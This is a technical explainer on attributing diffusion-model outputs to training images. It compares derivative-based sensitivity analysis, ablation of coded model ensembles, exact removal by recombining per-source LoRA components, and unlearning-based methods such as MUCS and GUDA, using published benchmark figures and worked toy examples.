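To test the predictions, Scarvelis and Solomon trained one model on 10,000 CelebA faces and another on handwritten digits. They then retrained each model on a mixture that gave a new group of images 10% of the total weight. For the faces, the new group was 495 photographs that CLIP matched to "a photo of an old man". For the digits, it was characters in printed typefaces. In a second test, they trained the finished models further on the new group alone.

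For each picture, the predicted change is correlated with the actual change from the same starting noise, and the table gives the median correlations. The baseline predicts that each generated picture will move straight towards a partner image from the new training data. It chooses the partners by optimal transport, which keeps the total distance between the pairs small.

| Test | Sensitivity analysis | Optimal transport |
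|---|---|---|
| Faces, retrained | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Digits, retrained | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Faces, trained further | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Digits, trained further | 0.51 | 0.42 |

The method predicts the direction of change with correlations well above the baseline. But a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about 21% of the variation in the pixel changes, even if the predicted changes are the right size. Some of the remainder may come from differences between training runs, which could have been measured by retraining on the same data, with nothing removed.

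The test also added a whole group and removed nothing. At ordinary weight, one extra photograph among 10,000 would change the mixture about a thousandth as much as this group did. Each dataset had only one new group, so the results don't show whether the method could tell which of two groups had caused a change. They also don't show whether the predicted changes have the right size, because correlation doesn't measure size. In the image experiments, Scarvelis and Solomon kept the ratio $q_t/p_t$ between 0.1 and 10 for numerical stability, which further alters the predicted size. For a single photograph, this ratio would often be far outside that range at low noise.

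### When the picture jumps

Even an exact derivative can fail to predict a change in the generated picture. One example is a deterministic generator that follows the ideal score for the training points -1, 0 and 3. In one dimension, the generator keeps starting values in order, so the lowest third end at -1, the middle third at 0 and the highest third at 3. After one point is removed, the lower half of the starting values end at the lower remaining point and the upper half at the higher one. The table shows the result for three starting values drawn from a standard normal distribution.

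| Starting noise | All three points | Without -1 | Without 0 | Without 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| -0.25 | 0 | 0 | -1 | -1 |

Slightly changing a point's weight moves only the boundaries between the thirds, so none of these finished values would change. The derivative is zero in every row, so sensitivity analysis would predict no change for any removal, including those that change the result by 3.

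The starting values 0.25 and -0.25 both end at 0, but the first result depends on the point -1 and the second on the point 3. DAS and TID add noise to the finished picture, so they would give the two results identical attribution scores, as would any other method that uses only the finished picture.

Real generators don't simply reproduce their training images, and their pictures can change more gradually. This is presumably why Scarvelis and Solomon's predictions correlated with the actual changes at all. But if removing an artist's work would turn one composition into another, a prediction based on a derivative could miss almost all of the change.

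## Can switching off parts of a model replace retraining?

Ablation generates the new picture with a model that never trained on the removed image, rather than predicting the picture from a derivative. To do this without retraining, the generator must be made of separately trained parts, arranged so that switching off some of them removes only that image's influence.

Dai and Gifford built such a generator in 2023 as an ensemble of diffusion models, each trained on a different subset of the images. At every denoising step, each model predicts the noise in the same noisy picture, and the program averages their predictions. To remove a training image, the program drops every model that trained on it and generates again from the same sampling seed with the remaining models.

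### A code for every image

A binary code determines the subsets. Each image gets its own string of ones and zeros, with one digit per model, and every string contains the same number of ones. Model $j$ trains on the images whose code has a one in place $j$. Four models with two ones per code can handle six images:

| Image | Code | Models trained on it | Models left after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
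| A | 1100 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B | 1010 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |
| C | 1001 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 |
| D | 0110 | 2, 3 | 1, 4 |
| E | 0101 | 2, 4 | 1, 3 |
| F | 0011 | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |

Removing image A switches off models 1 and 2. Model 3 trained on B, D and F, and model 4 on C, E and F, so together the remaining models have still learned from all five other images.

Dropping every model trained on image A always leaves at least one model trained on any other image B. Each image has its own code, and all codes have the same number of ones, so B's code must have a one where A's code has a zero. The model at that position trained on B but not on A, so it remains.

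An ensemble of $n$ models, with $n$ even and ones in half the places, has

$$\binom{n}{n/2}$$

codes available. That is 6 for four models and 705,432 for 22. Adding two more models multiplies the number by almost four, so the number of models needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of images. A billion images would need 33 models. A result in combinatorics called Sperner's theorem shows that no other choice of subsets could cover more images with the same number of models.

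Training 22 models takes 66 days on one graphics card, at the three days per model assumed earlier for paintings. A full set of leave-one-out models would take 411 years. Generation is slower, because every denoising step runs all the models and every removal needs a new picture. With 50,000 training images, Dai and Gifford needed up to a few days to generate all the alternative versions of one picture.

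The ensembles produce reasonable pictures. Dai and Gifford measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better generators. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble scored 5.0 and a single model 4.2. On their largest set of celebrity faces, the ensemble scored 3.4 and the single model 3.9. Ensembles trained on only a few hundred images did worse than single models, and Dai and Gifford note in their 2026 paper that such ensembles tend to produce blurry pictures.

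### Differential ablation

Differential ablation estimates the new pictures without generating them. Let $c$ be a list with one weight for each model, and let $G(c)$ be the picture that the weighted ensemble generates from a fixed sampling seed. In the complete ensemble, every weight is 1. Write $u$ for that list. If half the models trained on an image, removing it sets their weights to 0 and raises the others to 2. The first-order estimate of the new picture is

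$$G(c)\approx G(u)+J\,(c-u)$$

The matrix $J$ has one column per model, describing how each pixel changes as that model's weight rises. Computing $J$ for a batch of 12 to 16 pictures takes about two hours. After that, estimating the effect of each removal takes only one matrix multiplication, so the program can rank hundreds of thousands of images. In the 2023 experiments, this method predicted pixel changes better than simpler shortcuts, such as dropping the models only at the last denoising step.

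An influence function becomes more accurate as the training set grows, because each image then accounts for a smaller share of the loss. Differential ablation doesn't have this advantage, because every removal changes every model's weight by 1, whether the training set has 300 images or 300,000.

The estimate also depends heavily on which code an image happens to get. With 22 models, every predicted change is a combination of the same 22 columns, even if there are 50,000 images. Images with opposite codes, such as A and F in the table, always get predicted changes of equal size and opposite direction, even if the images have nothing in common.

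When Dai and Gifford searched a large set of celebrity faces in their 2023 paper, the same few training images appeared among the ten most influential for many different pictures. They describe these images as "generally influential", but an image could also appear influential for every picture because its code switches off the most unusual models. Assigning new codes and training the ensemble again would show which explanation is right.

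### The comparison with 385 retrained models

In 2024, Dai and Gifford compared ablation with real leave-one-out retraining. They trained an ensemble of 16 models on 384 handwritten digits, with a separate code for each image. They also trained 385 single models, one on the complete set and one with each digit removed. All 385 used the same training seed, and they replaced each removed digit with an all-black image. They repeated the experiment with 384 images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing.

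For each of 1,024 generated pictures, Dai and Gifford ranked the training images by removal effect, measured as the pixel distance between the original picture and the one generated after the removal. They checked how well the ensemble's ranking and the single model's ranking each agreed with a ranking by visual similarity, rather than comparing the two directly, because the ensemble and the single model are different generators. The table shows how many pictures had at least one training image in both the top eight by removal effect and the top eight by pixel similarity.

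| Method | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 272 | 296 |
| Leave-one-out retraining | 283 | 306 |
| Differential ablation | 838 | 659 |
| Expected by chance | 159 | 159 |

Ablation and retraining both agree with visual similarity more often than chance would explain, since the chance figure has a standard deviation of only 12. The differences between the two methods are too small to mean much. Four other measures of visual similarity showed the same overall pattern.

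These counts show that ablation and retraining agree about equally often with a third ranking, but not that the two methods pick the same images. For at least 469 of the digits, neither method's top eight contained any of the eight most similar images, so the counts don't show whether the two lists matched. Even when both lists contained some of the most similar images, they may have contained different ones.

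A more informative test would directly compare the two lists for pictures generated from the same sampling seeds, since separately trained diffusion models often produce nearly the same picture from the same noise. It would also need a second set of models retrained with a different training seed, because K and Søgaard found that retraining classifiers with different seeds gave almost unrelated lists. Even a perfect substitute for retraining might therefore match one set of retrained models poorly.

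The evidence is better for whole classes of images. Dai and Gifford trained ensembles of six models with one code for each of ten classes, and compared them with 11 retrained models. Removing a class reduced its share of the generated images by similar amounts in the ensembles and the retrained models. But removing a whole class is a much larger change than removing one image.

The counterfactual radius (the largest change that any single removal produces) declines as training sets grow. Dai and Gifford retrained another 1,282 models for their 2026 paper to check that this decline is not an artifact of ablation. That experiment compares overall sizes of change, so it also doesn't show whether ablation and retraining identify the same images.

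### Why is the first-order version closer to visual similarity?

Differential ablation is supposed to approximate ablation, so its count should be close to 272, but it is 838. For at least 566 of the 1,024 digits, more than half, differential ablation's top eight must therefore have included one of the most similar images when ablation's top eight did not. For clothing, the two lists differ for at least 363 pictures.

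The error must come from how changes build up during generation. Within a single denoising step, the first-order formula is exact because the ensemble's prediction is a weighted average. But the ablated ensemble then continues from a slightly different noisy picture, which changes all its later predictions. Differential ablation approximates these changes only to first order, around the path that led to the original picture. The training images with the most effect near that path may well be the ones that resemble the picture, which would explain the high count.

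This bias is a good reason not to judge an attribution method by whether its highest-ranked images look right. On that test, differential ablation would seem far better than retraining, and Dai and Gifford warn against treating agreement with visual similarity as a measure of performance. The result doesn't prove that other first-order methods have the same bias. Influence functions, for instance, use a different calculation, which approximates a change in one network's parameters.

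### Half the ensemble is missing

The main objection to ablation is that it removes far more than one image. If each image is in half the subsets, removing it switches off half the models. Murata and colleagues point out that this leaves a smaller ensemble than retraining without that image would produce.

The three training points -1, 0 and 3 show how much this can matter. Three models are enough if each code has two ones. Model 1 then trains on -1 and 0, model 2 on -1 and 3, and model 3 on 0 and 3. For the noisy input 2.5, the ideal outputs of the three models are -0.05, 2.99 and 2.86, and the ensemble's output is their average, 1.93. The table compares the change after ablation with the change after rebuilding all three models without the removed point, and with the change in a single ideal model trained on all the points.

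| Point removed | Ensemble, ablated | Ensemble, rebuilt | Single model, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | +0.92 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| 0 | +1.06 | -0.27 | +0.14 |
| 3 | -1.98 | -2.28 | -2.90 |

Ablation makes -1 look almost half as important as 3, although removing -1 and rebuilding the ensemble has hardly any effect. Ablating -1 switches off model 1, the only model that didn't train on 3. The output rises because all the remaining models trained on 3, so the rise has little to do with -1 itself.

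In a larger ensemble, the imbalance is smaller but doesn't disappear. With 22 models, each image is in 11 of them. After a removal, about nine in ten of the other images are in four to seven of the remaining 11 models, and a few are in almost all or almost none. Every removal therefore gives the rest of the training set slightly different weights.

Dai and Gifford proved in 2023 that keeping the other images equally represented after every removal takes at least as many models as images, which would defeat the purpose of the code. We can see why from a table with a row for each of $N$ images, a column for each model, and a 1 wherever the model trained on the image. Equal representation means that each image is in the same number of models, say $a$, and each pair of images shares the same number, say $b$. Multiplying the table by its transpose gives an $N\times N$ matrix with $a$ on the diagonal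 and $b$ everywhere else. That matrix has an inverse whenever $a$ is larger than $b$, but it could not have one if the table had fewer than $N$ columns.

Even without any imbalance, averaging fewer models changes the prediction. If individual models' predictions vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of 11 models typically differs from the average of all 22 by

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{11}-\frac{1}{22}}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{22}}\approx 0.21\,\sigma$$

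The earlier rough estimate for CIFAR-10 was that a single image changes the loss by about 0.5% of the standard deviation between training seeds. If the same is true of predictions, losing half the ensemble changes them about 40 times as much as losing one typical image. The ensemble would need around 40,000 models, nearly as many as there are training images, to make the two effects equal.

An experiment in the 2023 paper suggests that this problem also occurs in practice. Dai and Gifford used seven models and seven kinds of handwritten digit, with codes chosen so that the remaining digits stayed equally represented after each removal. Removing the kind of digit the ensemble had drawn changed the result to a different digit 93% of the time, but removing an unrelated digit also did so 43% of the time. They say they can't tell how much of the 43% is real influence and how much comes from reducing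 the ensemble to four models.

MIT's article on the 2026 paper quotes a description of ablation as "the first exact method" for efficient large-scale deletion. "Exact" is fair if it means that none of the remaining models trained on the deleted image. But an artist may ask what the generator would have made without their picture. That question is about a complete ensemble built without the picture, and ablation only approximates what that ensemble would make.

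Ablation is much better at ruling out a training image's influence than at finding it, because a change in the picture may come from the missing models rather than the removed image. If the picture barely changes even with half the ensemble gone, the removed image was almost certainly unnecessary for it.

### One component per source

Murata and colleagues designed a generator that avoids the smaller-ensemble problem. They divide the training data by source, such as one artist's portfolio, and train a separate component on each source alone. They start from SDXL, a released text-to-image model, and never change its parameters. Each component contains a LoRA, a compact set of adjustments to the network's parameters. It also contains statistics about the source's captions, which help to determine when the LoRA is relevant. For a prompt $c$ and a set of sources $S$, the generator uses the parameters

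$$\theta_S=\theta_0+\sum_{g\in S}w_g(c)\,\Delta\theta_g$$

where $\theta_0$ are SDXL's own parameters, $\Delta\theta_g$ is the LoRA for source $g$, and $w_g(c)$ is its weight for that prompt. To remove a source, the program discards its component and recalculates the weights from the components that remain. Murata and colleagues call this recombination.

They count a removal as exact only if it gives the same picture as a generator rebuilt without the source, for every prompt and every sampling seed. Rebuilding has to use the same training seed. They prove that recombination is exact under three conditions:

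1. The shared settings, including the base model and all constants, are the same whichever sources are present.
2. Each component depends only on its own source's data, the shared settings and random numbers assigned to that source.
3. The generator uses only the prompt, the sampling noise, the shared settings and the available components. It always gives the same result for the same inputs, and the order of the sources makes no difference.

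Retraining the generator without one source would produce the same components for all the other sources, because none of them depended on the removed data. The generator would then perform the same calculation on the same components, so it would produce the same picture as the original generator with that source's component switched off.

A coded ensemble does not meet the second condition, because each model trains on many images. In the example with six images, rebuilding without A would still train models 1 and 2 on their other images, whereas ablation discards both. If each source has its own component, rebuilding without one source produces a generator with one fewer component, so ablation leaves nothing to replace.

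### Choosing the weights without breaking exactness

The simplest rule, which gives all components equal weight, meets the conditions but doesn't work well. Murata and colleagues tested prompts for a particular invented character in a particular artist's style, and equal weights never produced both the character and the style.

A selector trained on all the sources could learn which components suit each prompt, but switching off a source would then no longer exactly match retraining without it. The selector's weights for the remaining sources would still depend on the removed data, whereas a full rebuild would include training a new selector without that data. Murata and colleagues found that the old and new selectors' weights differed for every picture. When they removed a source unrelated to the prompt, the picture made with the old selector differed from the correctly rebuilt generator's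 by a distance of 0.026. That error is larger than the 0.019 change caused by removing such a source in their own system, so it could easily hide the effect being measured.

Their solution is to have each component calculate its own relevance from its own data. The program splits the prompt into units $u$: the whole prompt, single words and pairs of neighbouring words. For each unit, component $g$ calculates a score $r_g(u)$ for how much better the unit matches its captions than a fixed set of generic prompts. A fixed formula turns these scores into shares. If $R(u)$ is the total of all the available components' scores for a unit, the share of component $g$ is

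$$\frac{r_g(u)}{R(u)+w_0}$$

Each source's final weight is its largest share of any unit. The constant $w_0$ (30 in the text-prompt experiments) reserves part of each unit for the base model. If no source is relevant, all the weights are close to zero and the generator behaves almost like SDXL.

Suppose two artists' components have scores of 270 and 90 for a mountain scene, out of a total of 390 for all components. Their shares are 0.69 and 0.23. If the first artist leaves, the total falls to 120 and the second artist's share rises to 0.75, so the second artist's style can dominate the image.

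Recalculating the other weights after deleting a component is essential, because otherwise each of two near-identical sources would look indispensable. Murata and colleagues compared recalculation with leaving the other weights unchanged. After they removed one of two artists who covered the same subject, the correct character and a suitable style appeared together in 66% of pictures with recalculated weights and 37% with the old ones. For characters with two near-identical sources, removing one source left the character in 75% of pictures with recalculated weights and 3% with the old ones.

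### How well does it work?

The main experiment used nine sources, four of them virtual artists and five invented characters. All the training pictures were synthetic, so Murata and colleagues knew which sources each prompt needed. The table shows how often the generator drew the requested character in the style of an artist who covered the subject.

| Generator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0% |
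| One LoRA trained on all the data | 21% |
| Language model chooses the components | 26% |
| Relevance scores | 50% |
| Relevance scores with two refinements | 64% |

One refinement stops the source of a named character from competing for the rest of the prompt. The other discards conflicting parameter changes during the early denoising steps. Both follow fixed rules, so removal remains exact. At least for these prompts, the pictures were no worse than those from ordinary joint training.

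To check that removal was exact, Murata and colleagues made 72 removals with each of seven ways of combining the components, and compared the pictures with those from a separate program that loaded only the remaining components. The pictures matched bit for bit every time. This confirms that the recombination step works as intended, but it doesn't test whether retraining a component would reproduce it, because both programs used the same stored components. That part of the argument depends on how the components were trained.

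Exact removal also lets researchers test attribution methods without retraining. Murata and colleagues generated pictures with all nine sources, then calculated the denoising loss on each picture for 64 random subsets of the sources. They used these losses to measure the LDS of several methods.

| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.40 |
| DINOv2 similarity | 0.47 |
| Weights used to combine the components | 0.70 |
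| D-TRAK | 0.72 |
| Exact removal of one source at a time | 0.78 |

D-TRAK did much better here than the 0.15 to 0.27 it typically reached in tests on single training images. This is unsurprising, because it had to rank combinations of nine very different sources instead of thousands of similar photographs, and variation between training runs couldn't obscure the result. Random sampling still added some noise to the losses. Two halves of the same loss measurements had a correlation of only 0.83, so the 0.78 for exact removals is close to the highest score we could expect.

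### What recombination cannot answer

Recombination works only for generators built with separate components from the start. It can't show what a released model with jointly trained parameters would have produced without an artist's work. Training a new generator with separate components wouldn't settle the question either, because it might depend on its sources differently. The large gap in success rates between separate components and a single LoRA trained on everything suggests that the two approaches use the same data quite differently.

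The guarantee doesn't cover the base model either. If SDXL's original training data included an artist's paintings, removing that artist's component would leave whatever SDXL had already learned from them. Murata and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing their characters, but a real artist's work may be in both SDXL's training data and the component's.

The shared constants could also carry influence from a removed source, because Murata and colleagues chose them using prompts designed around all the sources. To check, they repeated the choice for the text-to-image generator after each of 17 different removals. The constants stayed the same in 14 cases, and the changes in the other three had small effects on the pictures. The guarantee also covers the repeated choice if the program makes it by a fixed rule from the remaining components.

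Switching off components is harder to use for single images. Each image could in principle have its own component, but a component takes up about 186 megabytes, so 50,000 of them would need more than 9 terabytes. Each would also have only one picture to learn from. If each component covers one artist instead, finding the effect of a single painting still requires retraining that artist's component. This takes far less computation than retraining a whole generator, but the result would again depend on the training seed.

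## Does making a model forget give a better estimate?

Unlike recombination, which needs a generator built from separate components, unlearning only requires further training of an ordinary finished model. In principle, one could unlearn a single training image, measure how much the loss on a generated picture rises, and use the result in place of a retraining run. But every training image would need its own unlearned model. In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) took about two minutes to unlearn one picture from a generator trained on the 118,287 photographs of MS-COCO. At that rate, unlearning every photograph would take 164 days.

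They therefore reverse the procedure and unlearn the generated picture, as if it had been in the training set. The training images whose denoising loss then rises most get the highest attribution scores. This takes one unlearned model for each generated picture instead of one for each training image. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) proposes the same reversal. It argues that changing a model requires gradients, which take more computation than running the model, so it makes sense to change the model for a few generated pictures and only run it on the many training images.

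### Why the reversal should work

To first order, the two directions give the same ranking. Unlearning the generated picture $\hat{x}$ with one small step of size $\gamma$ moves the parameters by $\gamma H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\theta,\hat{x})$, which raises the loss on a training image $x_i$ by

$$\gamma\,\nabla\ell(\theta,x_i)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\theta,\hat{x})$$

Apart from the constant in front, this is the influence function's formula for how much removing $x_i$ raises the loss on $\hat{x}$, with the two images swapped. The Hessian is symmetric, so the swap doesn't change the result. The swap works only if the loss is what's being measured. If the measurement is the generated picture's pixels, there is no matching quantity to compute for a training image.

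The three training points -1, 0 and 3 show what happens when the changes are larger. Suppose the generated picture is the value 2.5. This example uses only the noisy input 2.5, for which the ideal output is 2.85. Unlearning 2.5 pushes the output up, away from 2.5. The table gives changes in squared error. The last two columns include each point's weight, because noise turns some points into 2.5 much more often than others.

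| Training point | Change in loss on 2.5 after removing the point | Influence function's prediction | Change in loss on the point after a push of 0.1 | After a push of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 6.37 | -0.10 | -0.02 | 0.66 |

The influence function and the small push give the same ranking, with 3 last, although 3 is the only point whose removal matters much. The output lies between 2.5 and 3, so a small push away from 2.5 brings it closer to 3. The larger push moves it past 3 and gives the correct order. Unlearning can therefore detect an effect that the first-order formula misses, but only if the push is large enough, and the symmetry argument doesn't show how large it must be.

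Beyond first order, the case for the reversal rests on experiments. According to Serrà and colleagues, both 2024 papers found that the effects in the two directions correlate significantly. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* also reports detecting leaked data in CIFAR-10 with 100% accuracy, compared with 30% for an influence function. Leakage usually means that the training set contains copies of test images, so detecting it is an easier test than retraining without the highest-ranked images.

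### Protecting the rest of the model

Simply raising the loss on one picture damages everything else the model has learned. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues penalise changes to parameters that matter for the training set. They minimise

$$-\ell(\theta,\hat{x})+\frac{N}{2}(\theta-\theta_0)^\top F\,(\theta-\theta_0)$$

where $\theta_0$ are the original parameters and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. They keep only the diagonal of $F$, which has one number for each parameter: the average squared gradient of the loss over the training images. A parameter with a large number is expensive to move. They also change only the small part of the network that connects words in the prompt to regions of the picture.

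On the MS-COCO model, the unlearning method takes a single step, which makes it almost an influence function with a very rough estimate of the curvature. The main difference is that it measures each training image's new loss by running the changed model on that image, whereas an influence function would predict the loss from a gradient.

For each of 110 generated pictures, the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 highest-ranked training images were removed and the model was retrained from scratch, which took about 16 hours per model. Removing the top 500 images ranked by unlearning raised the loss on the picture as much as removing 57,500 random images. The equivalent figure was 55,800 for D-TRAK and 44,300 for DINO similarity. Unlearning's lead over D-TRAK is within the margin of error, and D-TRAK's removals changed the pixels of the regenerated pictures more. Without the penalty, unlearning did no better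 than random removal.

D-TRAK's altered loss works well in TRAK, but using it for unlearning made the results worse.

Wang and colleagues also ran a control that most retraining tests lack. For 40 of the pictures, they used the retrained models to regenerate other pictures too. With 500 images removed, the average squared pixel difference was 0.054 for the target picture, 0.039 for pictures with similar prompts and 0.041 for unrelated ones. The removals therefore had some effect specific to the target, but unrelated pictures changed about three quarters as much.

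### Forgetting until the picture is gone

Serrà and colleagues go much further than one small step. Their method, MUCS (mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew), keeps training the model on the original data while raising the loss on the generated picture. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ell(\theta,x)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\ell(\theta,\hat{x}),\,\ell_{\text{null}}\big)\big]$$

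The first term is the ordinary training loss, which helps the model retain everything else. The second rewards forgetting the picture, with $\lambda=0.2$. The constant $\ell_{\text{null}}$ is the loss of an untrained network with random weights, and the second term gives no further reward for a loss above it. Unlearning stops when the loss on the picture reaches 95% of $\ell_{\text{null}}$, so pictures that are harder to forget take more steps. The average on MS-COCO was 109 steps.

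A model in this state is barely better than an untrained network at denoising the picture. A model retrained with one photograph left out would do far better, so the attribution scores can only rank the training images, not estimate how large an effect removing one would have.

To calculate the attribution score of image $i$, MUCS compares its loss before unlearning, $\ell_{ij}$, with its loss afterwards, $\ell'_{ij}$, for 100 combinations $j$ of noise level and noise:

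$$a_i=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100}\frac{\ell'_{ij}-\ell_{ij}}{\ell'_{ij}+\ell_{ij}}$$

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Dividing by the sum of the losses makes the change relative, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as 0.33 and a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 counts as 0.09. Both models and all training images get the same 100 combinations. The loss on an image varies greatly with the noise, and using the same noise cancels much of that variation, just as reusing a training seed does when comparing two training runs. The noise levels are the ones the generator passes through when it makes a picture, except the last 30%, which affect only fine detail.

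The next table gives the average AUC in Serrà and colleagues' retraining test (chance is 0.5). The last column gives the computing time per generated picture on one H100 graphics card.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench | MS-COCO | Minutes per picture, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.1 |
| DINO similarity | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.72 | under 0.1 |
| D-TRAK | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 57 |
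| DAS | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 67 |
| Mirrored influence (2024) | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 34 |
| Unlearning with Fisher penalty (2024) | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 36 |
| MUCS | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 23 |

MUCS clearly beats the gradient-based methods on CIFAR-10 and ArtBench, and more narrowly on MS-COCO. TID, which also uses gradients, later outscored MUCS on ArtBench and MS-COCO.

Reusing the noise matters most. When Serrà and colleagues used separate noise for each comparison on MS-COCO, the average AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.61, which is worse than ranking by resemblance. The AUC fell by 6% when they replaced the relative change in loss with a simple difference, by 5% when they drew noise levels from the training distribution, and by 4% when they used a fixed 109 steps without $\ell_{\text{null}}$. According to Serrà and colleagues, earlier unlearning methods compared losses under different noise,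 so most of the improvement over those methods may come from measuring the loss more carefully.

### Unlearning a whole class or style

Unlearning the training data directly, without the reversal, becomes practical when the training images are treated as groups. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so it needs only ten unlearned models, which can be reused for every later picture. *GUDA* takes this approach and checks it against leave-one-group-out retraining.

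To unlearn a class, the method changes the network's prediction target for noisy images from that class. The new target is a weighted average of the noise that would have turned each image from the other classes into the same noisy image, with more weight on the images most likely to have produced it. The ideal denoiser computes the same weighted average. In the three-point example, unlearning the point 3 would change the target for the input 2.5 to -0.05, exactly the output after retraining. A second term keeps the network's predictions for the remaining classes close to the original ones.

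The full form of this objective is equivalent, on average, to training on only the remaining images. The practical version uses only the ten nearest images, omits a correction for how common each noisy image would be without the removed class, and runs for 20 passes through the data instead of 2,400.

Text-to-image models need a different target, because removing a style also removes the prompts that describe it. *GUDA* keeps the object in the prompt and replaces the description of the style with that of a remaining style, usually a similar one. "Energetic" and "dynamic forms" might become "sketchy" and "soft shading". The network then learns to respond to the old prompt as the original model responded to the new one.

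The table shows how often each method picked the same most influential CIFAR-10 class as retraining did. Random guessing would match retraining 10% of the time.

| Method | Same top class | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 2 hours |
| DAS | 71.6% | 35 hours |
| CLIP similarity | 66.2% | under a minute |
| D-TRAK | 60.9% | 31 hours |
| TRAK | 11.8% | 31 hours |
| Retraining | reference | 208 hours |

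GUDA and DAS are practically tied on accuracy, so the main gain is in speed. Their rankings of all ten classes also agreed only weakly with retraining, both with rank correlations of about 0.27. Each class had only one retrained model, so some of this disagreement may come from the training seed.

The choice of measurement made a difference of similar size. The researchers used the same retrained models but replaced the lower bound on the log-probability with an estimate of the log-probability itself. The two measurements agreed on the top class for only 68% of the pictures. With the estimate, GUDA's agreement with retraining fell to 64.5% and DAS's to 63.9%.

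GUDA identified the most influential of 16 artistic styles for 45.6% of 320 pictures, compared with 33.8% for visual similarity. Wang and colleagues' method, which unlearns the generated picture, did worse than guessing. GUDA took 9 hours, while retraining the reference models and comparing them took 46. The comparison didn't include DAS or D-TRAK, so it can't show whether unlearning beats gradient-based methods on styles.

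### A fast imitation, and plain resemblance

Unlearning a generated picture is quick, but measuring the new loss on every training image is slow. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) avoids this step by training a small network to imitate the slow method's rankings, much as TIDE imitates TID.

They first improved the slow method by replacing the diagonal Fisher matrix with the more accurate EK-FAC. They then applied it to 5,000 generated pictures, scoring only the 10,000 training images that looked most similar to each one. The small network learns to turn DINO's description of an image and CLIP's description of its caption into a new list of numbers. Comparing the lists for a generated picture and a training image predicts how highly the slow method would rank that training image. In 10% of the training examples, they used an image from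 outside the 10,000 and gave it the lowest rank, so that the network would also learn to recognise irrelevant images.

The table shows the results of retraining without each method's top 1,000 images from MS-COCO. The loss figures are in thousandths and the squared pixel differences in hundredths. Most of the standard errors are about 0.2.

| Method | Rise in loss | Pixel difference | Time per picture |
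|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 3.5 | 4.1 | none |
| Pixel similarity | 3.6 | 4.3 | 0.6 seconds |
| CLIP similarity, captions | 4.2 | 4.3 | 0.01 seconds |
| CLIP similarity, images | 4.7 | 4.6 | 0.01 seconds |
| DINO similarity | 5.6 | 5.3 | 0.01 seconds |
| TRAK | 5.8 | 4.7 | 3.8 minutes |
| D-TRAK | 6.6 | 6.4 | 47 seconds |
| Unlearning, diagonal Fisher matrix | 6.7 | 5.7 | 2.3 hours |
| Unlearning, EK-FAC | 7.1 | 6.2 | 2.3 hours |
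| Fast imitation | 6.4 | 5.3 | 0.02 seconds |

The imitation is about 440,000 times as fast as the method it copies, and faster than the generator, which takes 21.5 seconds to make a picture. Preparing it took about 1,250 hours of computation, as much as 78 retraining runs. Removing the images it picks raises the loss beyond the rise from random removal, by about 80% as much as removing the slow method's picks does. DINO reaches nearly 60% with no preparation, and the imitation does no better than DINO on the pixel difference.

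Plain resemblance is therefore a stronger competitor than one might expect of a method that doesn't use the generator. With 4,000 images removed, DINO's choices raised the loss more than TRAK's did. In Serrà and colleagues' tests, DINO matched DAS on MS-COCO but was far behind on CIFAR-10 and ArtBench. The choice of encoder also matters. Removing 1,000 images chosen by DINOv2, the newer version, raised the loss by only 4.3 thousandths.

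Serrà and colleagues tried combining MUCS's ranking with rankings by image and prompt similarity. This raised the AUC on MS-COCO from 0.76 to 0.80 but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 0.90 to 0.71, so resemblance sometimes adds useful information and sometimes adds mostly noise. A user couldn't tell which case applied without retraining.

Wang and colleagues also built a fast imitation of the slow method for Stable Diffusion, but they could check only that it reproduced the slow method's rankings, because retraining would have taken too much computation. For one prompt that mentioned magical owls, both methods ranked pictures of owls highly, although the generated picture had none. Those pictures may have influenced how the model interpreted the prompt, or the slow method may have been wrong and the imitation may have reproduced the error.

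### Compared with first-order formulas

Which approach takes less computation depends on how many generated pictures need explaining. MUCS was faster than D-TRAK and DAS in Serrà and colleagues' tests, but Wang and colleagues needed only 47 seconds per picture for D-TRAK after storing 30 gigabytes of compressed gradients. Reversed unlearning can't save as much work in advance, because it makes a new model for each generated picture and then has to run the whole training set through that model. If the time grew in proportion to the number of training images, the 23 minutes MUCS takes for CIFAR-10 would become more than ten months for a billion images.

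Unlearning also has more settings to get wrong. The 2024 method with the Fisher penalty roughly matched D-TRAK in its developers' tests but scored close to chance in two later tests. Sony AI researchers ran both later tests to evaluate methods of their own, so they may not have found the best settings for this one. Its lists for different pictures also overlapped heavily in Serrà and colleagues' test, which suggests that it was partly measuring how easily the model forgets an image in general.

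GUDA's agreement with retraining on the top class fell from 73% to 61% with half as many passes through the data, and to 52% with a tenth of the weight on forgetting. First-order formulas can be just as sensitive to their settings. In the same experiments, increasing DAS's damping tenfold reduced its agreement from 72% to 29%. Measuring these effects required retrained models, which a user trying to avoid retraining would not have.

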